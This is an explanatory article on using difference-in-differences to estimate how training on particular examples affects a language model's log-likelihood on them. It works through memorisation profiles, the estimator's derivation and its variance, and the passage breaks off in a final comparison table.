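# Difference-in-Differences for Attributing Model Behaviour to Training Examples

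## Background: causal questions about training data

Difference-in-differences (DiD) is a statistical method from econometrics for estimating the effect of an event on the people, firms or places that experienced it. Researchers measure how an outcome changed from before the event to after it, then subtract the change over the same period in a comparison group that did not experience the event. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024) applied the method to language models in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*. In their version, the event is training on a particular piece of text, and the outcome is how well the model predicts that text.

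The method estimates how training on a given text changes a model's performance on that text. This effect is the difference between the model's actual performance and its counterfactual performance, which is how it would have performed if it had never trained on the text. Lesci and colleagues call this difference memorisation. It is relevant to copyright and data protection, as well as to the study of how models learn.

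Models can predict many texts well without having seen them because the texts are easy, such as a list of the months or a run of consecutive numbers. A high score on a text therefore doesn't show that training on it caused the score. One common test of memorisation checks whether a model, given the opening of a string, continues it word for word. Lesci and colleagues point out that treating success on this test as memorisation assumes the model would have failed without training on the string. That is reasonable for a long and complex string, which a model has almost no chance of producing without having seen it. For a short or simple string, the test can't distinguish memorisation from ease of prediction.

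### Batches, checkpoints and scores

A language model assigns probabilities to sequences of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, determine those probabilities. Developers shuffle the training data, divide it into batches and go through the batches in order. At each step the training procedure computes how badly the model predicts the current batch and moves the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the error:

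$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta_{\text{old}}; B)$$

Here $\theta_{\text{old}}$ and $\theta_{\text{new}}$ are the parameters before and after the step, $B$ is the batch, and $L$ is the loss, which measures the error. The gradient $\nabla L$ points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and the learning rate $\eta$ sets how far the parameters move in the opposite direction.

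Developers of large language models commonly make a single pass over the data. Each training example (one unit of training data, usually a fixed-length sequence of tokens) then enters training at only one step, unless the data contain copies of it. That step divides training into a period before the model has seen the example and a period after.

Developers also save copies of the parameters, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. A researcher can use these to score any text with the model as it stood before and after the text appeared in training. Scoring requires running the model but not training it, so it takes little compute compared with training.

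The usual score is the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the whole text. A model builds up that probability token by token, so the log-likelihood is a sum:

$$\log p_\theta(x) = \sum_i \log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

Suppose a text has two tokens, and a checkpoint gives the first a probability of 0.5 and the second a probability of 0.1 given the first. The text then has a probability of 0.05, and its log-likelihood, the natural logarithm of that probability, is about −3.0. If a later checkpoint raises only the second probability, to 0.4, the log-likelihood rises to about −1.6. Values closer to zero mean better prediction.

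A rise like this one, between a checkpoint before the model trained on the text and one after, does not isolate the text's effect. The model was also learning from everything else in the meantime, and would probably have improved on the text anyway. Developers can see this general improvement in a held-out set, a collection of examples they never train on and normally use to check how the model does on unfamiliar material. DiD uses the held-out set as the comparison group.

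### Potential outcomes, confounding and randomisation

Statisticians have a standard notation for such questions, the potential outcomes framework, developed mainly by Donald Rubin. A treatment is the intervention under study, here training on an example. Each unit, here each example, has one potential outcome for every treatment it might receive. In this case, the outcomes are the example's log-likelihood if the model trains on it and its log-likelihood if the model does not. The effect of the treatment is the difference between the two. Only one of these outcomes occurs for each example, so the other cannot be measured from any checkpoint of the actual model.

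Researchers therefore fill in the missing outcome from other units, which can introduce confounding. A confounder is a common cause of the treatment and the outcome, and it makes the two correlate even where the treatment has no effect. The Nobel Prize's *Natural experiments help answer important questions* (2021), a popular background to that year's economics award, gives an example from schooling. Among men born in the United States in the 1930s, earnings were on average seven per cent higher for each additional year of education. But people who are good at studying may also be good at working, and might have earned more without the extra year. The size and even the direction of such a bias are hard to guess. Joshua Angrist and Alan Krueger used the accident of birth dates, which let some pupils leave school earlier than others, to estimate the effect at nine per cent, more than the raw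 association.

Training data can have the same problem. A developer might remove near-duplicates from the training set but not from the held-out set, or might deliberately fill the held-out set with hard texts. Even a model trained on neither set would then give them different scores.

Randomisation removes confounding. If a researcher assigns the treatment at random, the treated and untreated groups differ only by chance, and with enough units the difference between their average outcomes is close to the average effect. Model training already involves similar randomness, since shuffling the data determines when each example appears. If developers also pick the held-out set at random from the same pool, chance determines whether an example is used in training at all. Lesci and colleagues consider this common in machine learning but do not think it can be relied on, for the reasons given above.

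The most direct way to measure the effect of training data would be an experiment on whole models. In *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026) treat questions about training data as causal questions. Their ideal experiment is to train many models with the data and many without, then compare the average outcomes. The experiment needs many models because chance events in training, such as the random starting parameters, also affect the scores. However, a single frontier model requires tens of thousands of graphics processors, and its developers can afford to train it only once. Testing each example separately would multiply the number of training runs. The Pythia models, the public language models that Lesci and colleagues studied, go through about 97 million sequences in one pass over their training data. Researchers can reduce the number of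 runs by leaving out many examples at a time, but they still need many.

Experiments that need less compute than full retraining tend to measure a related but different effect. One shortcut is to use a small model, but it may not respond to a text as a large one does. Another is to fine-tune a finished model on the text, which means training it a little further. According to König and colleagues, such experiments tend to overstate how much private data a model leaks, because fine-tuning often goes over the same text several times, whereas a model typically soon forgets what it saw early in a single pass. Even full retraining has a drawback for studying one particular model, because it produces other models, and an average over them describes the architecture and training procedure in general rather than the model people are using.

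### Two groups, two periods

Economists have long had to work without randomised trials, which financial, ethical and practical constraints rule out for many important questions (Nobel Prize Committee, *Answering causal questions using observational data*, 2021). The alternative is a quasi-experimental design, which also has a treated group and a comparison group. A law, an administrative rule or some accident determined who received the treatment, rather than random assignment by the researcher, so the researcher has to argue that the comparison is fair. Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2026), in *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, call DiD arguably the most popular quasi-experimental design.

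The best-known example concerns the minimum wage. On April 1, 1992, New Jersey raised its minimum from 4.25 to 5.05 dollars an hour, while neighbouring Pennsylvania left its own unchanged. Card and Krueger (1994), in *Minimum Wages and Employment*, surveyed 410 fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and eastern Pennsylvania shortly before the increase, and went back to them about eight months after it. They measured employment in full-time equivalents, counting each part-time worker as half. The whole method rests on four averages:

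| Workers per restaurant | New Jersey | Pennsylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Before the increase | 20.4 | 23.3 |
| After the increase | 21.0 | 21.2 |
| Change | +0.6 | −2.1 |

The DiD estimate is the change in New Jersey minus the change in Pennsylvania, or 0.6 − (−2.1) = 2.7 workers per restaurant. Using unrounded figures, Card and Krueger got 2.76, an increase of about 13 per cent. The estimate is roughly twice its standard error. They found no sign that the higher minimum wage reduced employment, although conventional theory predicted that it would.

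Simpler comparisons of the same numbers give different answers. Employment in New Jersey alone rose by 0.6 workers per restaurant, but the region's economy was getting worse that year, and employment might have fallen without the new law. After the law took effect, restaurants in the two states had almost the same number of workers, but New Jersey's had started with nearly three fewer each.

The double subtraction deals with both problems. Shahn and Hatfield (2025), in *Generalizing Difference-in-Differences to Non-Canonical Settings*, set out the model that economists usually have in mind, in which the untreated outcome of unit $i$ at time $t$ is

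$$Y_{it}(0) = a_i + \lambda_t + \varepsilon_{it}$$

The term $a_i$ represents everything about unit $i$ that stays fixed, $\lambda_t$ is a shift that all units share in period $t$, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is noise. Taking the change within each state removes $a_i$, so it does not matter that Pennsylvania's restaurants were larger. Subtracting one state's change from the other's removes the shared shift, here the recession. Apart from noise, the remaining difference is the average effect of the treatment on the group that received it.

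All of this depends on the shift being the same in both groups, an assumption economists call parallel trends. Here it means that without the new law, New Jersey's restaurants would also have lost 2.1 workers and ended at 18.3. The estimate is the difference between 18.3 and the 21.0 measured in the survey. Nobody can observe the 18.3, but Card and Krueger had an indirect check, because some New Jersey restaurants were already paying 5.00 dollars or more and the law should have had little effect on them. Employment at those restaurants fell by 2.16 workers, compared with 2.28 in Pennsylvania in the matching sample. This similarity makes Pennsylvania a more believable comparison, though it doesn't prove that the lower-wage restaurants would have followed the same trend.

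The later dispute over the study was partly about measurement. *The Effect of New Jersey's Minimum Wage Increase on Fast-Food Employment*, which drew on payroll records from 230 restaurants, found that the standard deviation of employment changes was three times as large in the telephone survey as in the payroll data. Card and Krueger (1998) replied with *A Reanalysis of the Effect of the New Jersey Minimum Wage Increase*, which adjusted the payroll data for differences in how often restaurants reported and found no difference between the states in the growth of hours worked. So the finding of no job losses held up better than the gain of 2.76 workers. DiD does not correct a badly measured outcome. Measurement is easier with language models, because a researcher computes the log-likelihood directly from a checkpoint rather than relying on a manager's answers over the telephone.

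### From states to batches

Many policies reach different places at different dates, which economists call staggered adoption. For a long time, economists usually estimated the effects of such policies by fitting a single regression to all places and dates. Hull (2026), in *How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?*, explains that when effects differ between groups or over time, this regression can give some treated observations a negative weight, and the overall estimate can be negative even if every individual effect is positive. A newer method, which Brantly Callaway and Pedro Sant'Anna published in 2021, avoids this by making a separate before-and-after comparison for each group and date, using only units that are still untreated as the comparison. Hull applied both methods to published economics papers and found that the estimates had opposite signs in 14.9 per cent of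 comparisons. The estimates both had opposite signs and differed by a statistically significant amount in only 3.9 per cent, so the problem seems to be smaller in practice than in theory.

A single-pass training run has the same staggered structure. Each batch is a group, and the step at which the model trains on it, the treatment step $g$, corresponds to the date the policy arrives. The held-out set is never treated, so Lesci and colleagues give it $g = \infty$. Checkpoints correspond to survey waves, and log-likelihood corresponds to employment. Developers rarely save a checkpoint at every step, so in practice Lesci and colleagues pool all the examples that fall between two saved checkpoints into what economists call a cohort, and treat them as if the model had seen them at the same moment. This let them use Callaway and Sant'Anna's method to estimate effects for one particular model from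 its saved checkpoints, without training another.

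## The effect being estimated

### One example

Lesci and colleagues write $Y_c(x)$ for the outcome of example $x$ at checkpoint $c$, by default its log-likelihood. They write $Y_c(x; g)$ for the outcome that $x$ would have at checkpoint $c$ if the model trained on it at step $g$, and $Y_c(x; \infty)$ for the outcome if the model never trained on it. The effect of training on $x$ is the difference:

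$$\tau_{x,c} = Y_c(x; g) - Y_c(x; \infty)$$

Here $g$ is the step at which the model trained on $x$. Researchers can measure the first term, $Y_c(x; g)$, by running checkpoint $c$ on the text and recording the score. The second term is unobserved because it comes from a run that nobody carried out, with the same starting parameters and the same data in the same order, except for $x$. For held-out examples, researchers can measure $Y_c(x; \infty)$ but not the outcome after training on them.

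The log-likelihood of the two-token text from the background section rose from about −3.0 before the model trained on it to −1.6 afterwards. Suppose general improvement alone would have raised it to −2.3 by the later checkpoint. The effect of training on the text is then −1.6 − (−2.3) = 0.7, half of the total rise. A difference between two log-likelihoods is the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities, so an effect of 0.7 means that the model gives the text about twice the probability it would have without training on it ($e^{0.7} \approx 2$).

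This definition covers one use of one example in one model. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) uses a similar subtraction but averages over many models trained on different datasets. If the data contain near-copies of $x$, the model in the imagined run still trains on them and may predict $x$ well as a result. A single copy of a widely reprinted text can therefore have only a small effect, even if the model can recite the text.

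### The average over a cohort

Texts differ in how hard they are to predict and in how much a model would improve on them anyway, which makes $Y_c(x; \infty)$ difficult to estimate for a single text. Lesci and colleagues instead estimate an average over the examples that the model trained on at the same step:

$$\tau_{g,c} = \mathbb{E}\left[\tau_{x,c} \mid G(x) = g\right]$$

$G(x)$ is the training step at which the run used $x$, and the condition $G(x) = g$ restricts the average to examples used at step $g$. If developers saved checkpoints only at intervals, $g$ refers to a whole cohort of examples.

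Callaway and Sant'Anna (2018) introduced this quantity in *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods* as ATT($g$,$t$), the average effect at time $t$ on the units first treated at time $g$. ATT stands for "average treatment effect on the treated". In the minimum wage example, it is the effect on the states that raised their minimum wage in a given year, and other states might have responded differently. They note that the units with the most to gain from a treatment may choose to receive it early, in which case early and late groups differ in more than when they were treated.

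Developers can choose when a model trains on each example. If a developer saves the cleanest text for the end of the run, the average effect for a late cohort is the effect of training on clean text, and may be a poor guide to what training on an ordinary web page at that point would have done. The average is still valid for the examples the model did train on.

If developers draw the training examples independently from one distribution and then shuffle them, the examples used at any step are a random sample from that distribution, so $p(x \mid G(x) = g) = p(x)$. Then $\tau_{g,c}$ is also the average effect, across the whole data distribution, of training on a text at step $g$. If developers shuffle a fixed collection that they did not sample randomly, the conclusion covers only the texts in that collection. In either case, the average effect at one step may differ from the average at another,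 because the effect of training on the same text can depend on when it happens.

### The memorisation profile

The memorisation profile, as Lesci and colleagues call it, arranges the averages with one row per cohort and one column per checkpoint. The table below uses invented numbers for a run of 3,000 steps, with a checkpoint at the start and after every 1,000 steps. The cohort labelled 1,000 contains the examples the model trained on in steps 1 to 1,000, and so on. Each entry is an average effect on log-likelihood.

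| Cohort $g$ | $c$ = 0 | $c$ = 1,000 | $c$ = 2,000 | $c$ = 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| 2,000 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Lesci and colleagues distinguish three kinds of effect by their position in the table:

- Instantaneous effects ($c = g$) lie on the diagonal that runs 6, 5, 4. They measure how much training on a cohort changed its outcome by the first checkpoint after the model used it.
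- Persistent effects ($c > g$) lie to the right of the diagonal. In the first row, the effect of 6 shrinks to 3 and then to 2 as the model trains on other data and partly forgets the cohort.
- Residual effects ($c = T$, where $T$ is the last step) fill the final column, 2, 3 and 4. They are the effects that remain in the finished model.

The categories overlap, since the 4 in the corner is both instantaneous and residual. Each row shows one cohort at successive checkpoints, and each column shows different cohorts at the same checkpoint. Both the cohort and the checkpoint change along the diagonal.

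The cells with $c < g$ contain zeros because the model has not yet trained on the cohort. Until it does, the real run and the imagined run without the cohort have had the same updates, so their parameters are identical and every text gets the same score in both. This is the no-anticipation assumption, which the estimator also relies on.

*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) shows how such effects can develop from step to step. Researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model with the same initial weights and data order as an existing OLMo 2 model. At nine points in the run, they replaced an entire batch with new data that the existing model never trained on. The existing model's loss on a new batch therefore approximates the counterfactual outcome. The approximation is imperfect because the new run also included other experiments, and all the experiments together changed 1.8 per cent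 of the training tokens.

In the three cases plotted in detail, the loss on the batch kept falling after the step that used it and reached its lowest point about 25 steps later. The researchers suspect this is due to momentum, which carries part of each training update over into later steps. The loss then climbed back towards the level of the model that had never trained on the batch. "Instantaneous" is therefore a loose description when checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, because the diagonal cell averages over examples used anywhere from just before the checkpoint to almost 1,000 steps earlier. For most of these examples, the effect may already have peaked.

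### Choosing the outcome

The definitions work with any numerical measure of how well a model predicts a text. Lesci and colleagues compared log-likelihood, the average rank of the correct token and token accuracy. Studies of memorisation often use another measure, exact extraction.

| Outcome | What it measures | When it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence log-likelihood | Logarithm of the probability of the whole text | When the probability of any correct token changes |
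| Average rank | Position of the correct token in the model's ordering of all possible next tokens, averaged over the text | When a correct token overtakes another candidate or falls behind it |
| Token accuracy | Share of positions at which the correct token ranks first | When a correct token gains or loses first place |
| Exact extraction | 1 if the model reproduces a whole passage from its opening, otherwise 0 | When the passage becomes entirely right or stops being so |

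Suppose that at one position the correct token has a probability of 0.10, and two other tokens have probabilities of 0.50 and 0.20. If training raises the correct token's probability to 0.15, its log-likelihood rises by about 0.4, but it still ranks third. At 0.25 it can move up to second, which improves the average rank but not the accuracy. Accuracy improves only when the correct token ranks first, and exact extraction still fails if the model gets any other token wrong. If the correct token already ranks first, raising its probability from 0.6 to 0.95 changes only the log-likelihood.

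In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, Lesci and colleagues found that token accuracy mostly failed to detect instantaneous effects, while average rank and log-likelihood detected more of them. A zero in a profile based on accuracy may therefore mean only that the effect was too small to change which token ranked first.

Exact extraction is stricter still. Researchers usually test it with greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs its most probable next token, so it reproduces a passage only if the correct token ranks first at every position. If a model got each token right 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it would complete only about one in 200 passages of 50 tokens. At 98 per cent, it would complete more than a third of them. Real errors are not independent, but this example shows how a long period of gradual learning can look like a late jump in extraction.

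Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, observed such a lag in a Pythia model with one billion parameters. They followed 64 sequences from a list of those for which the finished model, given the first 32 tokens, could produce the next 32 exactly. By step 10,000 of 143,000, the model ranked the correct token first at more than 80 per cent of positions in these sequences, although it could not yet complete many of them exactly. The average loss on these sequences separated from that on comparison sequences within the first 1,000 steps. These results are evidence about timing, but they do not estimate the causal effect, because the sequences may also have been easier to predict.

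Eichin and colleagues also could not reproduce 10 to 20 per cent of the sequences that earlier researchers had listed as extractable from the same models. Only a small fraction of the tokens differed, and the likely cause was tiny numerical differences across different hardware and software. When the outcome is all-or-nothing, a difference that small can change it from 1 to 0.

A large effect on log-likelihood does not mean that the model will ever output the text. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, studied this gap with *The Da Vinci Code* and Llama 3.1 70B, which was trained on the novel. They measured the probability the model gave to 50-token passages from the novel and from a later book by the same author, published after the model's training data ended. No passage of the later book's own prose had a probability above $10^{-21}$,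 so they treated anything above that level as memorised. Passages covering 68.5 per cent of the novel met this threshold. But a text with a probability of $10^{-21}$ would take about $3 \times 10^{21}$ attempts to generate with 95 per cent confidence. With a limit of 100,000 attempts, one could expect to extract 12.3 per cent of the novel word for word.

The right measure depends on the question. Someone worried that a model will reproduce a copyrighted book may care most about extraction, while someone studying how training changes a model needs a measure that detects small changes, which is why Lesci and colleagues chose log-likelihood. The choice also affects whether the parallel trends assumption is plausible, because two groups can change equally on one scale and unequally on another.

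### Extraction and the zero counterfactual

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) defines a string as extractable if the model produces it by greedy decoding when prompted with the tokens that precede it in the training data. For example, a model might complete "My phone number is" with a number from its training data. Prompt and continuation lengths vary between studies. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) describes tests with prompts of 50 to 500 tokens and continuations of 50 tokens, and others with 32 tokens for each.

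The background section noted the assumption behind this test, that the model would have failed without training on the string. Let the outcome be 1 if a string is extractable and 0 if it is not. Lesci and colleagues then write the assumption as $Y_c(x; \infty) = 0$, which makes the estimated effect equal to the test result:

$$\hat{\tau}_{x,c} = Y_c(x)$$

If the model would have completed the string even without training on it, the true effect is 1 − 1 = 0, but a test that checks only whether the trained model completes the string still gives 1. Such a test can overestimate the effect but never underestimate it. For a group of strings, the share that the model completes equals the average effect plus the share that it would have completed without training on them.

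Cooper and colleagues measured how much apparent memorisation comes from a model's general ability to predict text. They tested OLMo 2 32B, whose training data are public, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training period and 5,000 from entries dated after it. Given 50 tokens of a passage, the model completed the next 10 for 7.54 per cent of the training passages and 1.84 per cent of the later ones. General ability to predict Wikipedia therefore accounted for about a quarter of the apparent memorisation. With a 50-token continuation, the rates were 0.74 and 0.04 per cent, and the 0.04 came from a single passage that overlapped with the training data.

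Zero therefore seems a good approximation for long passages of original prose. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) supports this with a test on *Great Big Beautiful Life*, a novel outside the training data. The models tested reproduced none of it, no matter how long an opening the researchers supplied.

Length is not enough, however, if the text is predictable or exists in many versions. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and collected the 50-token sequences whose second half each model could complete from the first. They then deleted every exact copy of those sequences from the data and trained new models from scratch. The new models still completed up to 40 per cent of them. When the researchers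 also deleted any passage that shared five consecutive tokens with a sequence, the models completed about 1 per cent, mostly predictable patterns such as counting in Roman numerals. In a similar test in *Train Once, Answer All*, the model completed over 60 per cent of 1,000 sequences without having trained on exact copies. Those sequences were sampled from memorised texts, among which software licences and other boilerplate were common.

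These percentages apply only to sequences that the original models could already complete. The zero assumption was wrong for a large share of those sequences.

Liu and colleagues deleted only exact copies from the training data, and found near-copies there for every surviving sequence they looked up. Cooper and colleagues argue that such cases do not undermine extraction as evidence of memorisation, because a model that trained on a near-copy has in effect trained on the text. The disagreement is largely about which counterfactual matters. To establish whether the model learned a passage from its training data at all, the counterfactual run should exclude the near-copies too. The effect $\tau_{x,c}$ measures only the contribution of one example, so the near-copies stay in.

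The prompt can also make the assumption fail. Cooper and colleagues asked an instruction-tuned version of OLMo 2 32B to repeat passages supplied in the prompt, and it copied training text and other text at equal rates. The counterfactual outcome in such a test is close to 1, regardless of the passage's length.

With log-likelihood, the counterfactual is a negative number that varies with the text and the checkpoint. Zero is not a useful approximation of it, because a log-likelihood of zero would mean that the model gave the text a probability of 1 without training on it.

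## The estimator, step by step

When the outcome is log-likelihood, researchers have to estimate what the log-likelihood of the trained examples would have been if the model had not trained on them. Lesci and colleagues describe two estimators that use held-out examples for this. The difference estimator compares the trained and held-out examples at one checkpoint, while the DiD estimator compares how much each group changed between two checkpoints.

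### The difference estimator

Suppose a researcher scores $n_g$ examples from cohort $g$ at checkpoint $c$. Their mean outcome is

$$\bar{Y}_c(g) = \frac{1}{n_g} \sum_{x:\, G(x) = g} Y_c(x)$$

and $\bar{Y}_c(\infty)$ is the same mean over $n_\infty$ held-out examples. The difference estimator subtracts one from the other:

$$\hat{\tau}^{\text{diff}}_{g,c} = \bar{Y}_c(g) - \bar{Y}_c(\infty)$$

The held-out mean stands in for the score that the trained examples would have had without training. To see what this costs, write $\mathbb{E}_g$ for an average over the distribution that cohort $g$ comes from and $\mathbb{E}_\infty$ for an average over the distribution of held-out examples. The expected value of the estimator, over all the samples a researcher might draw, is then

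$$\tau_{g,c} + \Big( \mathbb{E}_g[Y_c(x; \infty)] - \mathbb{E}_\infty[Y_c(x; \infty)] \Big)$$

The term in brackets is the gap that would separate the two groups at checkpoint $c$ if the model had trained on neither. If examples were randomly assigned to the cohort and the held-out set, this term is zero and the estimator is unbiased. If the held-out texts are harder than the training texts, the term is positive and the estimated effect of training includes a difference that training did not cause.

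### The DiD estimator

The DiD estimator also uses a checkpoint from before the model trained on the cohort:

$$\hat{\tau}^{\text{did}}_{g,c} = \big( \bar{Y}_c(g) - \bar{Y}_{g-1}(g) \big) - \big( \bar{Y}_c(\infty) - \bar{Y}_{g-1}(\infty) \big)$$

The first bracket is the mean change for the trained examples, and the second is the mean change for the held-out examples over the same checkpoints. The subscript $g-1$ refers to the step just before training on the cohort. When developers save only some checkpoints, it refers to the last one saved before the model was trained on any of the cohort's examples. For the cohort from steps 1,001 to 2,000, this is the checkpoint at step 1,000.

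The same four averages can be grouped differently:

$$\hat{\tau}^{\text{did}}_{g,c} = \big( \bar{Y}_c(g) - \bar{Y}_c(\infty) \big) - \big( \bar{Y}_{g-1}(g) - \bar{Y}_{g-1}(\infty) \big)$$

In this form, DiD is the difference estimator minus the gap before training. Shahn and Hatfield rearrange the parallel trends assumption in the same way. Assuming the two groups would have changed equally without treatment is equivalent to assuming the gap between them would have stayed the same size. The held-out texts can therefore be harder than the training texts, as long as they would have stayed harder by the same amount without training.

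### Why it recovers the effect

The proof starts from the quantity that the DiD estimator equals on average and turns it into $\tau_{g,c}$. Lesci and colleagues adapt it from Callaway and Sant'Anna. The starting point contains only observed scores:

$$\mathbb{E}_g[Y_c(x) - Y_{g-1}(x)] - \mathbb{E}_\infty[Y_c(x) - Y_{g-1}(x)]$$

**Step 1: potential outcomes.** The model trained on the cohort at step $g$ and never trained on the held-out set, so each observed score equals the matching potential outcome:

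$$\mathbb{E}_g[Y_c(x; g)] - \mathbb{E}_g[Y_{g-1}(x; g)] - \mathbb{E}_\infty[Y_c(x; \infty) - Y_{g-1}(x; \infty)]$$

Statisticians call this step consistency. Shahn and Hatfield note that it already assumes that treating one unit does not affect another. A later section discusses such effects, which are called interference.

**Step 2: no anticipation.** Training on the cohort cannot have affected its score at a checkpoint before the training happened, so $\mathbb{E}_g[Y_{g-1}(x; g)] = \mathbb{E}_g[Y_{g-1}(x; \infty)]$. Substituting this into the second term gives

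$$\mathbb{E}_g[Y_c(x; g)] - \mathbb{E}_g[Y_{g-1}(x; \infty)] - \mathbb{E}_\infty[Y_c(x; \infty) - Y_{g-1}(x; \infty)]$$

**Step 3: parallel trends.** Without training on the cohort, its mean score would have changed as much as the held-out mean did. The last term can therefore refer to the cohort instead of the held-out set:

$$\mathbb{E}_g[Y_c(x; g)] - \mathbb{E}_g[Y_{g-1}(x; \infty)] - \mathbb{E}_g[Y_c(x; \infty) - Y_{g-1}(x; \infty)]$$

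**Step 4: cancellation.** The term $\mathbb{E}_g[Y_{g-1}(x; \infty)]$ now appears once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign. Removing it leaves

$$\mathbb{E}_g[Y_c(x; g)] - \mathbb{E}_g[Y_c(x; \infty)] = \tau_{g,c}$$

Since a sample mean equals the population mean on average, replacing the expectations with the four sample means gives an unbiased estimator.

Only step 3 compares different groups of texts. If parallel trends fails and the other steps hold, the error in the estimate is the difference between the two untreated trends:

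$$\mathbb{E}_g[Y_c(x; \infty) - Y_{g-1}(x; \infty)] - \mathbb{E}_\infty[Y_c(x; \infty) - Y_{g-1}(x; \infty)]$$

Random assignment makes this zero, because two groups from the same distribution have the same expected change. The reverse does not hold, since two groups can change equally while having different levels. Lesci and colleagues therefore describe parallel trends as strictly weaker than the assumption behind the difference estimator. The section on parallel trends and no anticipation examines whether parallel trends holds in a real training run.

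### A worked example

The numbers below are invented. They are mean log-likelihoods for sequences of 2,048 tokens, scored at the checkpoints just before and just after the model trained on the cohort.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained texts | −5,210 | −5,150 | +60 |
| Held-out texts | −5,260 | −5,225 | +35 |
| Gap | 50 | 75 | 25 |

The simple difference after training is 75. But the trained texts were already ahead by 50 at the earlier checkpoint, when the model had seen neither group. The DiD estimate is 60 − 35 = 25, a third of the simple difference.

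Under parallel trends, the trained texts would have risen by 35 anyway, to −5,175. If they would instead have risen by 40, slightly more than the held-out texts, the true effect would be 20.

An effect of 25 spread over 2,048 tokens is about 0.012 per token, so training on a sequence made each correct token about 1.2 per cent more probable on average (geometric mean). For a whole sequence, the same effect multiplies a probability of only around $e^{-5175}$ by $e^{25}$, or about 72 billion. The per-token figure is easier to interpret and to compare between sequences of different lengths.

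### How precise the two estimators are

Lesci and colleagues show that DiD is usually more precise than the difference estimator, even though it uses four averages instead of two. They assume that every outcome has the same variance $\sigma^2$, in both groups and at both checkpoints, and that the researcher samples the examples independently.

The mean of $n$ independent outcomes has variance $\sigma^2 / n$, and the variances of two independent means add up when one is subtracted from the other. The difference estimator therefore has variance

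$$\text{Var}(\hat{\tau}^{\text{diff}}) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n_g} + \frac{\sigma^2}{n_\infty}$$

For DiD, the basic unit is the change in one example's score. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the example's scores at the two checkpoints, the variance of the change is

$$\sigma^2 + \sigma^2 - 2\rho\sigma^2 = 2\sigma^2(1 - \rho)$$

A high correlation makes this small. A text full of rare names scores badly at both checkpoints, and subtracting one score from the other removes most of what makes it unusual. Averaging over each group and adding the two variances gives

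$$\text{Var}(\hat{\tau}^{\text{did}}) = \frac{2\sigma^2(1 - \rho_g)}{n_g} + \frac{2\sigma^2(1 - \rho_\infty)}{n_\infty}$$

where $\rho_g$ and $\rho_\infty$ are the correlations in the two groups. The appendix by Lesci and colleagues misprints the second denominator as the size of the trained cohort, when it should be the size of the held-out set.

If both groups have the same correlation $\rho$, the DiD variance is $2(1 - \rho)$ times the variance of the difference estimator. DiD is therefore more precise only when $\rho > 0.5$. Below that, the second subtraction adds more noise than it removes. Lesci and colleagues expect the correlation to be strong because features such as a text's vocabulary and grammar affect its score at every checkpoint.

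With 100 trained examples, 2,000 held-out examples and a correlation of 0.95, the variance is $0.0105\,\sigma^2$ for the difference estimator and $0.00105\,\sigma^2$ for DiD, ten times smaller. The misprinted denominator would give $0.002\,\sigma^2$ for DiD, nearly double the correct value. To match DiD, the difference estimator would need ten times as many examples in each group. A cohort may not contain that many, and the number of examples the model trained on at a given step limits the precision however much computing power is available.

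If $\sigma$ is 300 in the worked example, the standard error is about 31 for the difference estimator and 9.7 for DiD. The gap of 50 before training is about 1.6 standard errors, so random sampling alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten. DiD is therefore useful even when developers choose the held-out set at random, because it removes accidental gaps as well as systematic ones.

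With these sample sizes, the trained cohort accounts for about 95 per cent of the variance, so doubling the trained sample would cut the variance almost in half, while doubling the held-out set would barely reduce it. The standard error also grows with the spread of scores. If $\sigma$ were 1,000, the standard error of DiD would be 32, and an effect of 25 would be indistinguishable from zero unless the correlation were well above 0.95.

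The relevant correlation is between checkpoint $g-1$ and checkpoint $c$. It is likely to weaken as the checkpoints move apart, so estimates of long-lasting effects tend to be less precise than estimates of instantaneous ones. The first cohort is a special case because its baseline is the untrained model. A randomly initialised model gives almost all tokens similar probabilities, so sequences of the same length have similar scores and the equal-variance assumption fails. The baseline gap is also close to zero whatever the texts are like, so DiD gives nearly the same estimate as the simple difference.

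### Could another weight do better?

The difference estimator ignores the earlier gap and DiD subtracts all of it. A researcher could also subtract part of it:

$$\hat{\tau}_\beta = \big( \bar{Y}_c(g) - \bar{Y}_c(\infty) \big) - \beta \big( \bar{Y}_{g-1}(g) - \bar{Y}_{g-1}(\infty) \big)$$

Setting $\beta = 0$ gives the difference estimator and $\beta = 1$ gives DiD. As Roth and Sant'Anna showed in *Efficient Estimation for Staggered Rollout Designs* (2021), every value of $\beta$ gives an unbiased estimate if the timing of treatment is random and there is no anticipation. The earlier gap is then zero on average, so subtracting any multiple of it leaves the expected value unchanged. The choice of $\beta$ affects only the variance, which is smallest at

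$$\beta^* = \frac{\text{Cov}(\text{earlier gap},\ \text{later gap})}{\text{Var}(\text{earlier gap})}$$

This is the slope of the best linear prediction of the later gap from the earlier one. Under the equal variances and common correlation assumed above, both gaps have the same variance $V$ and their covariance is $\rho V$. The estimator's variance is then $V(1 + \beta^2 - 2\beta\rho)$, which has its minimum, $V(1 - \rho^2)$, at $\beta = \rho$. The table compares the three choices, with the difference estimator's variance set to 1.

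| Correlation $\rho$ | Difference ($\beta = 0$) | DiD ($\beta = 1$) | Best weight ($\beta = \rho$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
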